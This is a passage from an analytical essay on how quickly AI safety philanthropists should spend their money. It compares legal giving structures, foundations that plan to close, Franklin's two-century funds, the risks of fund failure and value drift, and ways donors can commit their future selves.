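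The legal minimum of 5% a year rules out the plan that Manifund attributes to MacAskill, which is to give about 1.5% a year, at least for money already in a private foundation. The required amount also rises with the value of the investments. If a foundation's $10 billion in AI shares grew tenfold, it would have to raise its giving from $500 million to $5 billion a year, whether or not it had found enough good projects.

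A donor-advised fund has no such minimum, so the money can stay invested for decades, but it can fund little political work. The law could also change to force faster payouts. One commenter on *The case for investing to give later* (Hoeijmakers, 2020) pointed out that this would make giving less efficient, because donors would have to spend too much too quickly.

Some donors use a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary business that its owners can use for investments, grants and political spending. It has no minimum payout, and its owners can stop giving whenever they like. Moskovitz and Tuna set up an LLC to invest for profit and donate the earnings to their foundation, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna*.

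| Form | Least it must give | Political work | Who can change the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual private foundation | 5% a year | No campaigns, little lobbying | Its board, but not below 5% for long |
| Spend-down foundation | 5% a year, and everything by its closing date | No campaigns, little lobbying | Its board, which may have to move the date to slow down |
| Donor-advised fund | Nothing | Only what charities may do | The donor, at any time |
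| LLC | Nothing | Unrestricted by charity law | The owners, at any time |

### Foundations that plan to close

The Gates Foundation is the largest foundation with a closing date. It had planned to shut within 20 years of Bill Gates's death, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Gates Foundation, the World’s Biggest Philanthropy, Announces Plans to Shutter*. In May 2025, Gates announced that it would close on 31 December 2045 instead. If he died in 2045, at 89, the old plan would have let it continue until 2065.

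Gates wrote that there were too many urgent problems for him to hold on to money that could help people, and that he did not want to die rich. He told Fortune that spending sooner lets the foundation be very ambitious. Its aims include eradicating some infectious diseases, which suits a foundation closing in 2045 unusually well because nobody has to keep paying to fight a disease once it is eradicated.

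A foundation that plans to close in twenty years doesn't have to give very fast at first. The Gates Foundation had $77 billion when Gates pledged another $107 billion, according to PBS's *Bill Gates pledges remaining fortune to Gates Foundation* (2025). It plans to spend $9 billion a year through 2045, according to DevelopmentAid's *Gates Foundation sets $9 billion annual budget before 2045 closure*. That is 12% of the $77 billion but only 4.9% of the combined $184 billion. If the combined sum earned 5% a year, the foundation would still have about $190 billion in 2045. To use up the money by then, it would have to give nearly $15 billion a year.

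Gates expects the foundation to spend less than that. In Africa Solutions Media Hub's *Gates Foundation will double spending over next 20 years to accelerate progress* (2025), he puts the total at more than $200 billion and says the exact amount will depend on markets and inflation. The foundation could reach that total with a return of less than 1% a year. If its investments do better, it will have to raise its budget sharply, perhaps in its final years, when it has the least time to learn from mistakes.

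An AI safety funder who copied this plan would give too slowly for most of the forecasts. With η = 1 and no discounting, a funder with exactly twenty useful years gives about 5% of its money in the first year, less than half the rate for the Metaculus median. The funder would also run out of money in 2045, five years too early if AI took until 2050.

Atlantic Philanthropies, which Chuck Feeney founded in 1982, shows how long a planned closure can take. Its board decided in 2002 to spend everything, and it made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020, having given away about $8 billion. A funder that sets an end date because of AI has to choose both when to make its last grants and when those grants should have had their effect.

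Good Ventures has set no date for spending all its money, but in *Our Story* Moskovitz and Tuna write that they will continue "until we've moved the last dollar out the door". Their foundation has distributed more than $5 billion since 2011. Only about $10 billion of their $21 billion was in the foundation at the end of 2025, so the law required them to give about $500 million a year, or 2.4% of the total. They gave more than that in 2025, and their expected giving for 2026 is up to four times as much. They could reverse the increase without breaking any rule or missing a public deadline.

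### Funds built to wait

Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia when he died in April 1790. The cities were to lend the money to young married tradesmen and reinvest the interest. He didn't trust the cities not to spend the money early, so he barred them from spending any of it for 100 years and most of it for 200, according to the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn (2023).

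Franklin expected each city's £1,000 to earn 5% interest and grow to £131,000 after a century. If the city then spent £100,000 on public works, the remaining £31,000 would grow to £4,061,000 by the end of the second century. When and Where in Boston's *Franklin Fund is established* gives that figure and puts Boston's actual fund at almost $5 million in 1990, or roughly £3 million. Philadelphia had only $2 million, according to Stewart. Both cities started with the same sum and the same rules, so most of the gap between the cities probably came from how they managed the money.

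The payout date was as much a problem as the amount. Boston's money became available while Massachusetts had a two-year budget deficit of nearly $1 billion, according to *Bicentennial*, a book chapter on the two funds. After 200 years, Boston's fund would have covered about half a percent of that deficit. People in Philadelphia suggested using the money to reduce government deficits, build cheap housing or train apprentices. The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story* reports that the science museum received $850,000, which helped to pay for projects including an IMAX cinema. Franklin's rules allowed this because he had left the final decision to the cities and their states.

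Franklin's funds are evidence that careful rules can keep money in charitable hands for two centuries. But they are poor models for AI safety, because the cities had to wait until a fixed date even if they needed the money earlier. If a donor thinks transformative AI may arrive in 2032, a fund that cannot spend before 2040 could release its money too late.

A foundation can give slowly while planning to spend everything if a particular event happens. Klausner's *When Time Isn't Money* (2003) reports that the Gates Foundation was giving at about the legal minimum of 5%, but that Gates had said it would pay to distribute an AIDS vaccine worldwide even if that used up its whole $24 billion endowment. There was still no vaccine when Gates decided to close the foundation in 2045. A funder that holds its money for one event needs a second plan in case the event never happens, and an AI safety funder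 also needs one in case the event comes without warning.

The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which the charity Founders Pledge launched in 2021, lets a committee decide when to spend. It started with $1 million, according to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*. It is a trust inside a British charity, so the American 5% rule doesn't apply. The committee, which includes Trammell, invests the money in a global share fund until it judges that an exceptional opportunity has come. Meanwhile, it makes one small grant a year to stay in practice, which must be less than 1% of the fund.

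Founders Pledge lists $3.25 million invested in its Patient Philanthropy Fund. The fund's 2025 grant was $5,393 to METR, about 0.17% of that. The fund is so small that returns to its grants diminish very slowly, and its best plan is to give almost everything or almost nothing. Holding back is therefore reasonable even with short timelines if the committee expects a better use later. Founders Pledge describes it as an emergency fund for humanity, but the whole sum would pay for about a month of the support that Coefficient Giving's staff have recommended for Redwood. The fund would become an independent charity on reaching $100 million or its tenth anniversary. Without new donations, the anniversary will come first, since reaching $100 million would take about 70 years at 5% a year.

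### How often long-lived funds fail

A saved dollar is worthless to its donor if someone seizes it, if its managers lose it, or if they come to want something else, a change called value drift. The discount rate δ already covers such risks. If a fund has a yearly chance f of failing in one of these ways, the formula becomes

spending rate = r − (r − δ₀ − f − λ)/η

where δ₀ is the rest of the discount rate. A failure rate of 2% has the same effect as caring 2% less about good done a year later. Only a total loss belongs in f. If a government takes a tenth of the money, the fund can recover, so the loss lowers the return r instead.

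Estimates of f vary about a hundredfold. Government seizure of everything is the rarest failure. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* examines 23 major stock markets from 1900 to 2018, of which only Russia's and China's suffered a nationwide seizure. Giving larger markets more weight, it estimates a rate of about 0.05% a year. Allowing also for governments that target particular owners, it guesses 0.1%.

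Institutions fail more often than that. Trammell's tentative estimate of 0.5% a year came from a brief look at foundations and other institutions of the past thousand years that were meant to last. An estimate for nations gives the same rate. At 0.5% a year, a fund would have only a 37% chance of surviving for 200 years. But one reader objected that long survival can hide value drift, since the Catholic Church promotes different things today than it did in the 11th century. Franklin's two funds are also a biased sample, because people remember funds that lasted.

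About 4% of American nonprofits close each year. Hoeijmakers treats that rate as an upper bound on a fund's yearly risk of losing its money, because most nonprofits have to keep raising money and a fund with savings does not. He guesses that the risk of value drift is 2% a year for a committed donor with a well-designed fund. Surveys of people in effective altruism suggest a rate of about 10% a year for individuals, though one found a lower rate among wealthier people.

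The table shows how each rate affects the best spending rate, with η = 1 and no other discounting. The last two columns assume a 10% hazard. In the first, money becomes useless when transformative AI arrives, and in the second, it keeps a tenth of its value.

| Yearly failure rate | Chance the fund still works after 20 years | Best rate without AI | Best rate if money becomes useless | Best rate if money keeps a tenth of its value |
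|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (long-lived institutions) | 90% | 0.5% | 10.5% | 3.5% |
| 2% (committed donor's fund) | 67% | 2% | 12% | 8% |
| 4% (American nonprofits) | 44% | 4% | 14% | 11% |
| 10% (individuals) | 12% | 10% | 20% | 18% |

The fund's failure rate makes a modest difference to a donor who thinks money will be useless after transformative AI arrives, because the 10% hazard is already a strong reason to hurry. It matters far more to a donor saving for the years after arrival, who should more than triple the spending rate if the fund is as fragile as an ordinary nonprofit rather than as durable as Trammell's long-lived institutions.

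None of these rates comes from a period like the one AI safety funders are planning for. A government that takes control of the leading AI company, or a company that becomes stronger than the government, could seize or cancel property on a scale that the stock-market history doesn't include. One reader of Hoeijmakers's essay thought upheavals short of a catastrophe could easily wipe out a fund, and suggested a 1% annual risk of loss. Hoeijmakers largely agreed and revised his model. His essay argues that some dangers, such as an approaching war, would give a donor enough warning to change plans, but the donor would still need somewhere to send the money.

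Donors can lower the risk by dividing the money. If two equally rich donors with the same values live in different countries, a revolution in one destroys only half of their combined money. Splitting money among several trustworthy people also protects against value drift. In AI safety, however, one couple supplies most of the philanthropic money. The essay on discount rates suggests that very large donors could give part of their fortunes to smaller donors who share their aims, or set up separate organisations with some of their own staff. It says they rarely do so because they doubt that others will keep the same values or choose grants as well.

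### Binding a later self

A donor who fears becoming more selfish can put the money in a donor-advised fund, where they can no longer spend it on themselves but can still change their mind about which charities to support. Handing control to an independent board, as MacAskill suggests, also guards against that change of mind. Franklin did something similar in Boston, where he gave control to the town's elected officers and the ministers of its oldest Episcopalian, Congregational and Presbyterian churches, according to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*. He could rely on those offices being filled long after everyone he knew was dead.

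Rules that keep a board faithful to the founder also stop it from acting on better ideas. As a compromise, Hoeijmakers suggests letting trustees choose their own successors, so that the fund's values can change, but slowly and through people the earlier trustees respected. This may be too slow for AI. If forecasts move by years within a few months, a board has to be able to change its spending rate before its next members join.

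The formula for spending at the wrong rate shows how much a foundation can lose by fixing its rate in advance. Suppose a donor expects a median arrival 24 years away and binds a board to give 3.9% a year. If the median then moves to four years away, the best rate is about 18%, and the bound board does as much good as a flexible board with 47% of the money. The opposite mistake is worse, because a board that must give 18% a year when the best rate is 3.9% gives away most of its fortune in the first few years of a long wait. It does as much good as a flexible board with only 12% of the money. These figures assume that money is useless after arrival and that the board can never change its rate, so the losses they imply are upper limits for most real funds.

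Promises to grantees also make it harder for a donor to change plans. Good Ventures has committed $3.5 billion, about a sixth of the couple's wealth at the end of 2025, to GiveWell's recommendations for 2027 and 2028. Reid explains that this is partly to give organisations time to expand. But if AI timelines shorten sharply in 2027, the couple can't easily move that money to AI safety. A two-year promise seems a reasonable compromise, since it gives a charity time to hire people without tying up the donor's money for long.

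Donors can also bind themselves by letting other people make decisions. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she has changed her mind most about the importance of letting the people who understand a subject best set the direction, even when it feels less intuitive to her. Coefficient Giving's AI team began making grants in 2015, years before she shared its sense of urgency. If she and Moskovitz had made every decision themselves, they might have started later. The arrangement worked without legal restrictions, so they can still change the pace of giving or the people who make the decisions.

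A donor who keeps the money in a personal account or an LLC has the most freedom to respond to new evidence and can still fund political work, but is also the most likely to lose interest. At the rates above, an individual has a 59% chance of still intending to give the money to charity after five years, against 90% for a committed donor's fund. Keeping the money in private hands therefore makes sense only if the extra freedom makes each dollar that still goes to charity about one and a half times as useful. A donor who wants to fund election campaigns might believe that, but one who mainly wants to fund research has little reason to, and could move the money into a foundation or donor-advised fund now and still decide later how fast to spend it.
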